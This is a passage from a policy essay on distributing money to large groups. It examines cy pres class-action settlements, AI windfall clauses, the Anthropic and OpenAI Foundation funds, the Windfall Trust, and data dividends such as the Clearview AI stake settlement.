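3. Only then give it to an organisation, where possible one "whose interests reasonably approximate those being pursued by the class".

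The institute reasons that the money presumptively belongs to the class, and Higginbotham (2011) adopted that reasoning in *Klier v. Elf Atochem North America, Inc*. Few settlements cover anyone's whole loss, so a second payment rarely overpays people. Higginbotham makes an exception for members whose losses were a known sum that the first payment covered in full. The order favours people who claimed over people who did not.

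### Cases that limited the doctrine

*Klier* concerned a chemical plant in Bryan, Texas, that emitted arsenic. The $41.4 million settlement divided the class into people who were already ill, people who had been exposed but were healthy, and property owners. It set aside $2 million for medical check-ups for the healthy group, but only 329 of more than 12,000 people chose them, leaving about $830,000. Everyone agreed that sharing the remaining money among the whole healthy group was not worth the cost. That is surprising, because it came to about $66 each, and the FTC posts cheques for as little as $10.

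The trial judge gave the money to two museums, a local history library and a scholarship programme that carried the defendant's name. Ralph Klier, who had leukaemia and had received $6,500, asked the court to give the money to the people who were ill. The appeals court agreed, holding that the settlement required leftover money to go to class members as long as another payment to them was feasible and fair.

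Higginbotham's colleague Edith Jones agreed with the result but argued that leftovers should ordinarily go back to the company, since both sides had overestimated what the claims would cost. Her argument is persuasive when every injured person has been repaid in full. But when claiming is difficult, a small number of claims is poor evidence that the harm was small.

In the same year, Smith (2011), in *Nachshin v. AOL*, rejected a settlement that paid class members nothing. AOL had added advertisements to its subscribers' emails. The subscribers could have won at most about $2 million, or 3 cents for each of 66 million people. AOL agreed to give $110,000 to charities, about a sixth of a cent per subscriber. The recipients included a legal aid group and youth clubs in the Los Angeles area. Smith found that the gifts failed all three of the court's tests: they did not serve the aims of the laws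 behind the lawsuit, target the class, or make it reasonably certain that any member would benefit. Smith added that if the parties could not find a suitable charity, the trial judge should consider sending the money to the US Treasury.

In the 2013 *Baby Products* case, parents accused Toys "R" Us and several manufacturers of keeping prices high. The settlement fund was $35.5 million. Buyers without proof of purchase could get only $5, and no award could exceed three times its basic amount, according to Midpage's *In Re Baby Products Antitrust Litigation* (2013). The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which challenged the deal, says in *Baby Products Antitrust Litigation* that the class would have received less than $3 million, the lawyers $14 million and charities $18.5 million.

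The appeals court threw out the approval because the trial judge had not considered how little would reach the class. It wrote that charities should normally get only a "small percentage of total settlement funds" (quoted in JD Supra's *In re Baby Products Antitrust Litigation*). It also said that judges may cut the lawyers' fees when money goes to charities or back to the company. Debevoise's *Third Circuit Rejects Baby Products Antitrust Class Action Settlement* (2013) predicted that lawyers for the class would now push for larger payouts and easier proof requirements. Tying fees to the money class members receive gives their lawyers a reason to want an easy claim form, which none of the five rules does on its own.

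The Supreme Court has not decided whether a settlement can give all its money to charity. It considered the question in *Frank v. Gaos*, which concerned an $8.5 million settlement over Google passing people's search terms to other websites. Justia's *Frank v. Gaos* (2019) explains that the court sent the case back because it was unclear whether any named plaintiff had standing, meaning an injury concrete enough to bring the case. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, writing that payments to charities are not relief for absent class members, according to ABA Journal's *SCOTUS requires standing review of case challenging cy pres awards*.

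### Google's privacy settlements

By 2015, many federal appeals courts had criticised and severely restricted cy pres, as the Eighth Circuit noted. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and so hears many cases against technology companies, still approves settlements that pay only charities. In 2021 it approved $13 million for nine organisations over data that Google's Street View cars had collected from about 60 million people's wireless networks. Judge Bridget Bade, who wrote the ruling, also urged courts to reconsider the practice, according to Carlton Fields' *Cy Pres Settlements in the Ninth Circuit*.

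The court went further in August 2026, when it approved a settlement in *In re Google Location History Litigation* (Clifton and Forrest, 2026). Google had allegedly kept storing people's locations after they switched off a setting called Location History. The class had about 247.7 million members, three-quarters of the US population, so the $62 million fund came to 25 cents each. After $18.6 million in lawyers' fees and some smaller costs, the remaining $42.64 million went to 21 organisations that work on privacy. Judge Clifton wrote for the two judges who approved the deal, and Judge Forrest dissented.

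The trial judge had relied partly on estimates of what it would cost to process claims. Combined with the money left after fees, they give these payments:

| Claim rate | Cost of processing | Left for claimants | Each claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.9 million | $40.7 million | About $16 |
| 3% | $4.0 million | $38.6 million | About $5 |
| 7% | $8.2 million | $34.4 million | About $2 |

Even at the highest rate, processing would have used less than a fifth of the money.

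The people challenging the deal argued that Rule 23, which governs federal class actions, forbids settlements that pay only charities. Since 2018 the rule has required judges to consider how effectively a settlement distributes relief to the class. Clifton and Forrest both rejected the challengers' reading because the Ninth Circuit had approved the Street View settlement after that change. No amendment to settle the matter seems close. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules* (Vance, May 2026) lists three ideas for Rule 23 under study, but they concern payments to lead plaintiffs, alternatives to class actions, and settlements made before a judge certifies a class, not leftover money.

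### Whether a grant can stand in for a payment

A grant to an organisation is hard to defend as a substitute for paying individuals unless paying them is infeasible, the organisation's work benefits the same people, and whoever picks the organisation has no personal stake in the choice.

"Infeasible" can mean several things. Nobody disputed that postage alone would have cost more than the 3 cents due to each AOL subscriber. The location settlement is less clear. Clifton relied on the small sum per person and on Google's evidence that it could not tell who was in the class, since one person may have several accounts and several people may share one. Forrest replied that users might know or could find out how their own setting was configured, and that a signed statement with the usual audits might be enough. She also asked whether the limit for a trivial sum is five cents or five dollars.

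Forrest is more persuasive about the size of payments. When few people claim, an equal share that would have been trivial can become worthwhile, as it did in Facebook's privacy settlement. Clifton is more persuasive about verification, because software could easily complete a form that needs only a signature.

Clifton's strongest point about the benefit to the class is that privacy work can help everyone at once. The people challenging the deal expected about 1.5% of the class to claim a payment, which would have left out everyone else. The grants come to 17 cents per class member, so the work need not do much for each person to match an equal payment. Dechert's *Standing Question Prevents Clarity from Justices on “Cy Pres” Class Action Settlements* quotes Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg making a similar point during the argument in *Frank v. Gaos*. She said that, in practice, the class would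 otherwise get nothing.

Forrest answered that nobody would think an individual plaintiff had been compensated if the damages went to a charity. The benefit is also unmeasured. The Ninth Circuit's test requires an organisation's work to be related to the lawsuit and reasonably certain to help, but it doesn't cover how much the work helps or whether the organisation would have done it anyway. Some class members may oppose the recipients' politics, which Clifton considered unavoidable in a class of this size.

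The people who choose the recipients have a poor record of impartiality. In the AOL case, the trial judge's husband sat on the board of one of the charities. The appeals court ruled that she did not have to step aside, because he was one of about 50 volunteer directors and the mediator had suggested the charity. Forrest notes that an earlier Facebook settlement set up a new charity run partly by a Facebook executive, and that the Ninth Circuit allowed it. *The Missing Millions* (2024), a study of cy pres in securities cases, found recipients with little or no relationship to the class and some evidence of conflicts of interest. It attributed these problems to self-interest and inattention among lawyers, lead plaintiffs and judges. Its proposed remedies include compulsory disclosure and a judge's approval before any money is paid out. These would make favouritism harder, but the class would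 still have no say in the choice.

### When the reasoning would fit an AI windfall

An AI company that gives away its own profits is more like the medieval donor than a defendant. Until it promises money to particular people, none of them has a right to it, so the company can make grants from the start without showing that paying individuals is infeasible. If it has promised a dividend, or owes people for the use of their data, the recipients are much more like members of a class, and the institute's order, in which the company tries to pay them first, becomes a sensible default.

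Sanders's proposed $1,000 a person is far too large for distribution to be called infeasible. A worldwide dividend of about a dollar a person is closer to the Google cases, but a permanent fund can let small balances build up, which a judge can't do because the case has to close. A tiny yearly share is therefore a weak reason to make grants instead of individual payments, unless the fund will pay out only once.

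Choosing the recipients is harder. If unclaimed dividends went to a charitable fund that the company controlled, the company would still get much of the benefit of a low claim rate through its reputation, even if it kept none of the cash. An independent body would have to choose the grants, and the company should have no power to appoint its members.

Grants are best suited to people a payment has already failed to reach, such as adults with neither a phone nor a financial account. Funding clinics where they live would target the right group, although neighbours who had been paid would also benefit. Funding help with registration and identity documents might do more, because the fund could then pay them directly next time.

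## Windfall clauses and funds held by AI companies

A company giving away its own profits can set its own terms. A windfall clause fixes some of those terms in advance.

Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI developed the idea of a windfall clause in the full version of *The Windfall Clause* (2020). They define a windfall as yearly profits of at least about 1% of gross world product, the world's total economic output. They found that no company had ever earned that much. The oil company Saudi Aramco was the only one above 0.1%, and Apple made about 0.06% in 2018.

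### How the obligation grows with profit

The report's illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the slice of profit inside its bracket.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of that slice the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If P is the company's profit and G is gross world product, a company in the third bracket owes

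0.01 × (0.01G − 0.001G) + 0.20 × (P − 0.01G)

O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company that earns $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when they expect gross world product to be $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on its first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profits. Split equally among ten billion people, that would be about $49 each, so transfer fees would take only a small part.

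The 1% bracket is meant to give companies and distributors some practice before the sums become large. World output is now about $110 trillion, which puts the first threshold at about $110 billion. A company with profits of $200 billion would owe 1% of the $90 billion above that, or $900 million. Shared among everyone alive, that is 11 cents each, probably less than it would cost to send. Companies and distributors could therefore use the early years to test grants, or payments of $100 to nine million people, but not a worldwide dividend.

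### Why shareholders might accept it

Directors of a US company have to act in its interests, and Delaware courts expect corporate gifts to be reasonable in size. As a guide, they have used the tax deduction limit for such gifts, 10% of taxable income. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge a windfall clause by its expected cost on the day the company signs. A one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $488 billion 34 years from now, discounted at 5% a year, costs about $93 million today. Shareholders would normally have three years from signing to challenge the clause.

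This defence weakens as a windfall becomes more likely. If the chance is one in ten, the same promise costs about $9 billion. A company that waits until success is nearly certain may find the clause much harder to justify to shareholders.

The legal case also depends on the company getting something in return. O'Keefe and colleagues list goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk of hostile regulation. The company starts to get these benefits when it signs, decades before anyone receives money, so it has little commercial reason to plan how the money will be delivered.

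### Where the money would go

A company that signs the clause would pay a distributor, a separate body that is a party to the contract and could sue for the money. The report proposes that a good distribution system should use the money effectively, resist capture by powerful interests, give the public some voice, and be acceptable to the companies. These criteria can conflict, since letting a company influence the spending would make it more willing to sign but could make the system worse by the other three.

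The report sketches three possible distributors:

- A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, in which experts in fields such as public health and economics would make grants to highly cost-effective projects.
- A Windfall Trust, with everyone alive, or perhaps every adult, as an equal beneficiary. It could pay them or invest for future beneficiaries.
- An AI for Good Fund, whose teams would apply AI to shared goals such as the United Nations' development targets.

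Only the trust is designed to pay individuals. The report identifies who is eligible but gives no list of people, claims process, identity check or payment method. O'Keefe and colleagues call the three plans mere sketches and postpone the question of how to run a trust with so many beneficiaries.

They also leave open whether to divide the money equally among people or among countries. If 195 countries shared the $488 billion equally, each would get about $2.5 billion. That would be $250,000 per resident in a country of 10,000 people and less than $2 per resident in a country of 1.4 billion.

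### Shares in place of profits

Critics doubt that profits are a good trigger. Yelizarova points out that companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits and so delay reaching the threshold. *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause takes effect only after AI has already concentrated much wealth. A pledge of shares partly avoids both problems because it doesn't have to wait for a large profit. O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested shares as a variation and thought a schedule tied to the company's market value looked especially promising.

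Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, announced on 18 October 2026, combines a windfall clause with a company-held fund. Subject to stockholder approval, it starts with 5% of the company's shares, and the board may add 2% "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline". The wording doesn't specify whether each 50% increase is measured from the previous step or from the original baseline.

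| Company value, as a multiple of the baseline | Largest stake if steps compound | Largest stake if steps are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 7% | 9% |
| 5 | 11% | 21% |
| 10 | 15% | 41% |

The board decides whether to add each 2%, so the fund could also stay at 5% however much the company grows. A windfall clause would make the increases compulsory.

*Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), an article on the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, valued the first 5% at about $48 billion, using the price from the last private funding round. The article also noted that the announcement gave no approval date or baseline. If the fund spent 5% of that value a year, it could distribute $2.4 billion, about $7 for each American or $2,400 for each of a million displaced workers.

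The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. Anthropic chose this form so it could move between kinds of giving, and has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations. It cites AI's effect on jobs as an example of a problem the fund might address. Anthropic expects about 20% of its shares to go to the public good, including through the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth and a scheme that matches employees' gifts, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Most of that 20% is outside the fund, so the fund's rules would not cover it.

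### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, which O'Keefe and colleagues compared to a windfall clause. In October 2025 it reorganised as a for-profit company controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of that year ($140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made it the largest charity in the United States by assets.

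The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, roughly one dollar for every $4,000 of its stake. This comparison is harsh because the foundation took its new form only that October and unlisted shares are hard to turn into cash. Giving has since grown quickly. 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026) reported in early December 2026 that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million.

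The OpenAI Foundation gave nearly all its 2025 grant money, $40.5 million, to 208 US non-profits with no restrictions on its use, according to *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (2026), from the Chinese finance column 理财随手记. The column also describes an initial $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience, meaning technical work to keep AI systems safe and reliable. The Foundation lists both among its three initial priorities. OpenAI's proposal for a national public fund is separate from the Foundation's grants and commitments.

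### Paying the poorest first

Yelizarova works for the Windfall Trust, an organisation trying to develop the idea of a trust for everyone. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes its aim as a safety net that anyone in the world could use. According to Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, the assets would belong to all humanity, and the trust would pay the poorest people first, gradually raising a worldwide income floor.

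A strict floor tops up each person's income to a set level. With a floor of $1,000 a year, someone earning $400 would get $600 and someone earning $900 would get $100. This directs money precisely, but the payer must know everyone's income, and people near the floor gain little from earning more. Yelizarova suggests starting with the poorest communities. Giving everyone in a chosen community the same amount would remove the need to measure incomes, but it would pay some better-off residents and miss poor people elsewhere.

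Starting small would let the trust build its systems before it had money for everyone. At a dollar a day, the $900 million from the earlier example would support just under 2.5 million people for a year. But the poorest communities are likely to have the most people without phones, accounts or identity documents, so starting there would mean facing the hardest part of delivery first. The trust would learn a lot, but should expect high costs per person.

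### Five questions for each plan

The table compares the trust in the 2020 report with the two company funds and the present Windfall Trust's plan.

| Question | 2020 report's trust | Anthropic's fund | OpenAI Foundation | Windfall Trust's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which list? | None named | None named | Organisations it selects | None named; poorest communities first |
| What must a person do? | Undecided | Undecided | Nothing, since grants go to organisations | Undecided |
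| How does money arrive? | Undecided | Donations or direct payments | Grants | Regular payments, method undecided |
| Who keeps money not paid out? | The trust, for its beneficiaries | A company that Anthropic owns | The charity | The trust, for humanity |
| What is there to count? | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Grants and organisations | Nothing yet |

Missing details are understandable in plans that have no money yet. Anthropic has the most to settle soon about its fund, since the company went public in November and its shares now have a market price. To pay displaced workers, Anthropic would need a list of them, which it doesn't have. State unemployment offices know who has claimed benefits after losing a job, but not whether AI was the cause, and they have no record of many self-employed people. Anthropic would need the states' help, or it would have to ask workers to apply and prove why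 they lost their jobs.

Who keeps the unspent money matters more when the giver owns the fund. A charity generally can't return its assets to its founder, but a parent company can normally take back what its subsidiary holds unless a contract or the subsidiary's rules prevent it. Anthropic could remove doubt about whether it might take back the shares by making their transfer irrevocable.

### Grants or direct payments

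Grants to organizations are far easier to deliver than payments to individuals. The 208 non-profits that the OpenAI Foundation funded received an average of about $195,000 each, and presumably all had bank accounts and staff to handle the money. The same $40.5 million would have given each American about 12 cents.

Grants can also pay for things that individuals can't buy for themselves. For example, a research programme that pooled millions of $49 shares might be able to fund a new vaccine. Klinova, who works on AI for development at the United Nations, argues that poorer countries need a share of the wealth and also AI tools built with them and for their needs. O'Keefe and colleagues add that some charitable projects do much more good per dollar than others, so expert grant-makers could do more good than an equal split.

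That advantage depends on the experts choosing well and on there being enough good projects. A fund receiving $488 billion in one year would have to find and check hundreds of times as many projects as the OpenAI Foundation has approved so far, unless it made much bigger grants. Direct payments are easier to scale, since a payer with a working list can send each person $500 for almost the same administrative cost as $50.

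Direct payments also let recipients decide what they need, and leave the company less room to reward its friends. They are easier to check, because a count of people paid shows how many received the money, while a count of grants doesn't show how many people benefited or by how much.

Whether a fund should make grants or pay people directly depends mostly on how much money it has per person and whether a list of those people exists. Grants suit a fund with a few dollars for each person it is meant to help. The case for direct payments is much stronger once a fund has hundreds of dollars for each member of a group it can identify. Anthropic's fund would come to only a few dollars a year for each American, so direct payments would probably have to go to a limited group.

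The fund can do this because it is a company owned by Anthropic and doesn't have to qualify as a charity. O'Keefe and colleagues were unsure whether a trust that paid everyone would qualify. Anthropic's earlier giving went through organisations. In June, it promised at least 400 non-profits a $10,000 grant each, along with free credits for its Claude models (Fortune, 2026). The credits are useful to non-profits, but they also bring Anthropic new users, which cash to individuals would not.

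### Who chooses the recipients

In a class action, a judge has to approve the plan for distributing the money, and class members can object to it. A legislature that spends public money answers to voters. People who might benefit from a company's fund have neither protection, and people outside the United States have even less influence. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that the rivalry between the United States and China already strongly shapes how AI's benefits spread around the world.

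Three days after Anthropic's announcement, *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its support. Anthropic's board controls the fund unless the company creates a separate body to do so. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose existing trustees choose new ones, elects four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Stockholders elect the other three, and a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of that vote.

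Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested, which should make them less likely to put profit ahead of giving. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Recipients have no vote in either case. Anthropic has acknowledged that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors. The people with a legal right to object are therefore those who pay for the gift, and they are more likely to complain that the fund gives too much than that it chose the wrong recipients.

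Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, reports that the pledge came ahead of a record stock market listing and amid growing public hostility to AI. The timing suggests that reputation mattered. It also meant that investors who bought shares in the listing knew about the pledge and can't easily complain that it surprised them.

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, so a state attorney general can sue its managers for misusing its money. O'Keefe and colleagues note that attorneys general have little incentive to do so. The foundation also controls OpenAI, whose shares make up most of its wealth, so restraining the company could leave the foundation with less money to give away.

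A company can also weaken an independent board. After Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, a board was meant to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever still removed Ben & Jerry's chief executive after political disputes, and later spun off its ice cream business. Fortune (2026) compares this case with OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's trust has a stronger position on paper, since it elects most of the company's directors.

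O'Keefe and colleagues propose several safeguards for a distributor. At least two managers would have to approve each grant, no manager could approve one that mainly benefits their own country, and the fund would limit how much any country could receive. Its charter could also give a named outside organisation the right to monitor the managers and sue them if they stray from the fund's purpose. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation could adopt the last measure without giving up their shares, and it would work even before they chose any recipients.

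Recipients themselves could hold a legal right to the money. Yelizarova contrasts Alaska, where the state can cut or suspend the dividend, with the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, which pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue and protects the payments in tribal law. A company could give people a similar right by contract, but it would first have to decide who qualifies.

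## Data dividends

A data dividend offers one answer to the question of who qualifies for a company's money: the people whose data it used.

The term covers three different plans:

- **Payment by contribution.** Each person receives an amount that depends on the data they supplied.
- **Equal payment.** Every user of a service, or every resident of a country, receives the same amount.
- **A data levy.** Companies pay a charge for using data, and the money goes to public purposes.

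### From data as labour to royalty cheques

In his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier proposed paying people for what they add to the internet. The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl developed the idea in *Radical Markets* (2018), calling it "data as labour". They compare data to housework, valuable work that people have also long taken for granted and not paid for.

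*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018), which Lanier and Weyl co-wrote, argues that technology companies treat data as something users leave behind for free. This gives users little reason to supply good data and leaves most of the gains with the companies. One user can't bargain with a dominant platform, so the paper suggests more competition, regulation, or a "data labor movement" resembling a trade union. Lanier and Weyl hoped that paid data work might also give people income and a sense of purpose if machines took their jobs.

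Politicians took up the idea in a vaguer form. In February 2019 Governor Gavin Newsom said that Californians should "share in the wealth that is created from their data" (Fortune, 2019). He had asked his staff to work out a proposal, but StateScoop's *On ‘data dividend’ concept, California’s Gov. Newsom searches for workable strategy* called the details "fuzzy". California never adopted a data dividend. In 2020 Andrew Yang, who had run for president on a promise of basic income, started the Data Dividend Project. It asked people to sign up so that it could press technology companies for payment on behalf of the group.

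These proposals were mainly about personal data that companies used to sell advertising. By 2026 the argument had moved to the work that AI models learn from. James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, told a crowd that if AI companies use "our collective intellectual property, then we want our royalty checks" (Knight, 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an "AI Dividend" at the Center*). Royalties normally depend on how much of someone's work a company uses, but Talarico's plan would give every American citizen a stake in the AI companies. He was using an argument for paying people according to their contribution to support a dividend for all citizens.

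No major bill of 2026 is a pure data levy, but two come close. One would tax AI tokens, the small units of text that models process, to fund housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). The other would make the companies that benefit most from AI pay into a federal trust fund for workers (Senator Mark Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026).

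It is unclear whether AI companies already owe their contributors anything. Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, notes that courts have not settled whether training a model on copyrighted work is fair use. The TRAIN Act, a bill before Congress, would help copyright holders find out whether a developer had used their work. That would improve the list of works but would not identify the many people who wrote something online without registering it.

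### What one person's data is worth

Paying people for their contribution requires putting a value on each person's data. A simple measure is the marginal value, which is how much less the model would be worth without that data. Suppose a model trained on newspaper A's archive is worth $60 million, one trained on B's is also worth $60 million, and one trained on both is worth $100 million. Removing either archive lowers the model's value by $40 million, so paying both papers their marginal value uses only $80 million of the $100 million. The other $20 million goes unpaid because the archives overlap and neither paper gets credit for the part they share.

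Economists often use the Shapley value to divide the whole amount:

Shapley value = the average amount a supplier adds, taken over every order in which the suppliers could join

Newspaper A adds $60 million if it joins first and $40 million if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, $50 million. B's is the same. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists the properties that make this method attractive. The shares add up to the total, suppliers who contribute equally get equal amounts, those who contribute nothing get nothing, and values from separate tasks can be added together.

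The exact calculation becomes impractical with many suppliers because it requires the model's value for every possible combination of them. There are 2ⁿ combinations for n suppliers, or about a billion for thirty. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* estimates the answer by adding suppliers one at a time in 64 random orders, with a new evaluation after each addition. With a billion contributors, that is 64 billion evaluations. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) concludes that the method is practical only for sharing revenue among a few major data providers. Researchers also disagree about which measure of model performance should determine the payments.

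Even with unlimited computing power, a measurement of the value of an ordinary person's data would be mostly noise. Removing one person's posts from a training set that covers a billion people would usually change the model less than retraining it on the same data would, so the measured value could easily be negative.

The Shapley value suggests paying these people equally. If their data is roughly interchangeable, a perfect calculation would give most of the public about the same amount. Large differences would remain for suppliers with a lot of unusual material, such as publishers, but companies can identify many of these suppliers.

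Parallel, a start-up that builds a search engine for AI agents, already pays publishers and independent creators when agents use their work, according to *Compensation Design* (2026). It estimates Shapley values to set the payments. This is much easier than paying for training data, because the company knows which pages its search engine retrieved. An answer that draws on ten pages also has only 1,024 combinations of pages to consider.

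### A price per photograph

The facial recognition company Clearview AI can be used to roughly estimate what ordinary people's data is worth, because its product depends almost entirely on data that other people supplied. It copies photographs from public websites, turns each face into a numerical description, and sells a search service that finds other pictures of the same person.

In January 2024 Clearview was worth about $225 million, according to the Northern District of Illinois' *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*. Its database held about 10 billion images in October 2021. The table shows three amounts per image, using that count, and per person, assuming the database includes 250 million Americans. The 23% stake and the lawyers' fees come from the settlement described below.

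| Amount shared | Total | Per photograph | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole company | $225 million | 2.3 cents | 90 cents |
| A 23% stake | $51.75 million | 0.5 cents | 21 cents |
| The stake after lawyers' fees of 39.1% | $31.5 million | 0.3 cents | 13 cents |

The first row overstates the value of the photographs, because it includes the value of Clearview's software, staff and contracts. The database had probably also grown by 2024, which would lower the value of each image. Even at the first row's rate, someone with 100 photographs in the database would get a single payment of $2.25 if Clearview gave away the entire company. Their share of the stake after fees would be about 32 cents, less than the 50-cent transfer fee in the earlier small-payment example.

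A more valuable company could pay more. If five billion people had contributed data to Anthropic's models, the shares planned for its fund, worth an estimated $48 billion, would come to just under $10 per person. That too would be a single payment unless the fund kept the shares and paid out a little each year.

Many of these people would be impossible to find. Online writers may have used false names, closed their accounts or died, and other people copy their words without credit. The person in a photograph may not be the one who posted it. Contributors would therefore have to come forward and prove what was theirs, and almost nobody would do that for 32 cents.

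### The Clearview settlement

Clearview's settlement was an attempt to pay people with a share of an AI company. People began suing in January 2020, after The New York Times revealed what the company was doing. The class covered everyone who had lived in the United States between July 2017 and June 2024 and whose face had ever been in the database. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman, who approved the deal in March 2025, described the class as virtually anyone whose face had appeared online.

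Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so the settlement promised the class the value of a 23% stake as of September 2023. New investors could dilute this share, as they could the founders' shares. Class members would not receive shares themselves. The money would come from one of four events:

1. Clearview sells shares on the stock market.
2. Clearview merges or is sold.
3. A settlement master, a retired judge acting for the class, demands 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. This option expires on 30 September 2027.
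4. The settlement master sells the class's right to the money to another investor.

The value of a revenue share is uncertain, even though it looks like the safest thing to demand. Clearview's would produce $51.75 million only if the company earned about $304 million in revenue between March 2025 and September 2027, or roughly $120 million a year. The Seventh Circuit noted in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026) that Coleman had approved the deal without examining the company's revenue.

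Only people who filed a claim by October 2024 could be paid. Illinois has a strong biometric privacy law, so claimants there would get ten shares each. Claimants from California, New York and Virginia would get five, and all other claimants would get one.

Clearview didn't know the names or addresses of the people in its database, so the administrator, Epiq, relied on advertisements, search listings and press releases. Epiq estimated that these reached 70% of American adults an average of 2.6 times each, and expected 65,000 to 125,000 valid claims. If the class had 250 million members, between one in 3,800 and one in 2,000 would file a valid claim, far below the rate in the Facebook privacy settlement. When Coleman checked that the class was large enough to sue together, she used the expected number of claimants as its size, although the class covered most of the country.

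The few who claimed could have received sizable payments. Suppose 100,000 people claimed, spread across the states roughly in proportion to population, and the stake was worth $31.5 million after fees. One share would then be worth about $146, so claimants in Illinois would receive about $1,460. If everyone in the class had claimed, the average payment would have been 13 cents.

### What the states and the courts disagreed about

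Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia objected to the Clearview AI settlement. They argued that the deal had "severe flaws", according to Bloomberg Law's *States Granted Leave to Oppose Clearview AI Privacy Settlement* (2024), and that nobody knew whether class members would be paid at all. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reported that, on appeal, the states said the settlement should at least let people nationwide opt out of Clearview's database. Vermont also refiled its own suit in April 2025, according to the Vermont Attorney General (2025).

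Other objectors disliked being paid from the business they wanted to stop. One class member wrote that she wanted the behaviour to end, "not to be given a tiny fraction of the profits from it". Public Citizen's *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation* says the deal effectively required class members to endorse the activity they had sued over. Schaack's *Injury Equity* (2025) calls such deals "future stakes settlements" and argues that courts need stricter standards for them, because the payment is uncertain and the injured people become shareholders.

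Coleman accepted the stake because the class would probably have received nothing otherwise. A trial might have bankrupted Clearview, and some of its lenders would have been paid before the class. She thought an order restricting the company would add little, since an earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union had already barred it from selling access to most private customers. Claims under the laws of most states were also weak.

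In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit agreed with Coleman on the stake and the lack of restrictions, but it cancelled her approval because of how the settlement divided the money. All the class representatives who approved the deal came from the four states with larger shares. Nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would get one share, and a bigger share for one group meant less for the others. The court said it had no way to judge the ratios without separate representatives. It did not find the ratios unreasonable, and said that equal shares would have been unfair to people in Illinois.

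The case has gone back to the trial court, and the class can't receive money under the deal unless a judge approves a new version. Under the ruling, companies can still offer a stake instead of cash, but any data dividend that pays some contributors more than others could face the same dispute over who negotiated on behalf of those paid least.

### The five questions

| Question | Payment by contribution | Equal payment | Data levy |
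|---|---|---|---|
| Which list? | No list of contributors exists, except for some professional work | Tax, identity or population records, or a platform's accounts | None needed |
| What must a person do? | Claim, and show which data is theirs | Nothing, or a short claim | Nothing |
| How does money arrive? | Transfers, often too small to send | Transfer, cheque or account deposit | Public services or grants |
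| Who keeps money not paid out? | Other claimants, charities or the company, depending on the rules | The fund or the state | The state |
| What is there to count? | Claims, but not eligible people | People eligible and people paid | Money raised and spent |

Paying a platform's users equally is harder than paying residents equally, because a list of accounts contains duplicates and leaves out people who never joined but whose data the company collected.

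A levy avoids these problems by not paying individuals. But the government has to measure how much data companies use, and a company charged per gigabyte could compress its files or train abroad. Taxing tokens or profits is easier to administer, but the charge would then no longer depend on how much data a company takes from people.

### Whether payment should follow contribution

The main argument for linking payment to contribution is fairness. A novelist has given a model more than someone who posted twice, and an equal payment treats them alike. The counterargument is that differences among ordinary users are too small and uncertain to measure, while payments based on them could still be very unequal. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, simulated several designs using well-known datasets and found that seemingly harmless choices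 could concentrate the money among a few people or create gaps between demographic groups. Paying by volume is simple, but *AME* (2026) points out that it ignores real differences in value. This method would also reward anyone who used software to produce text in bulk.

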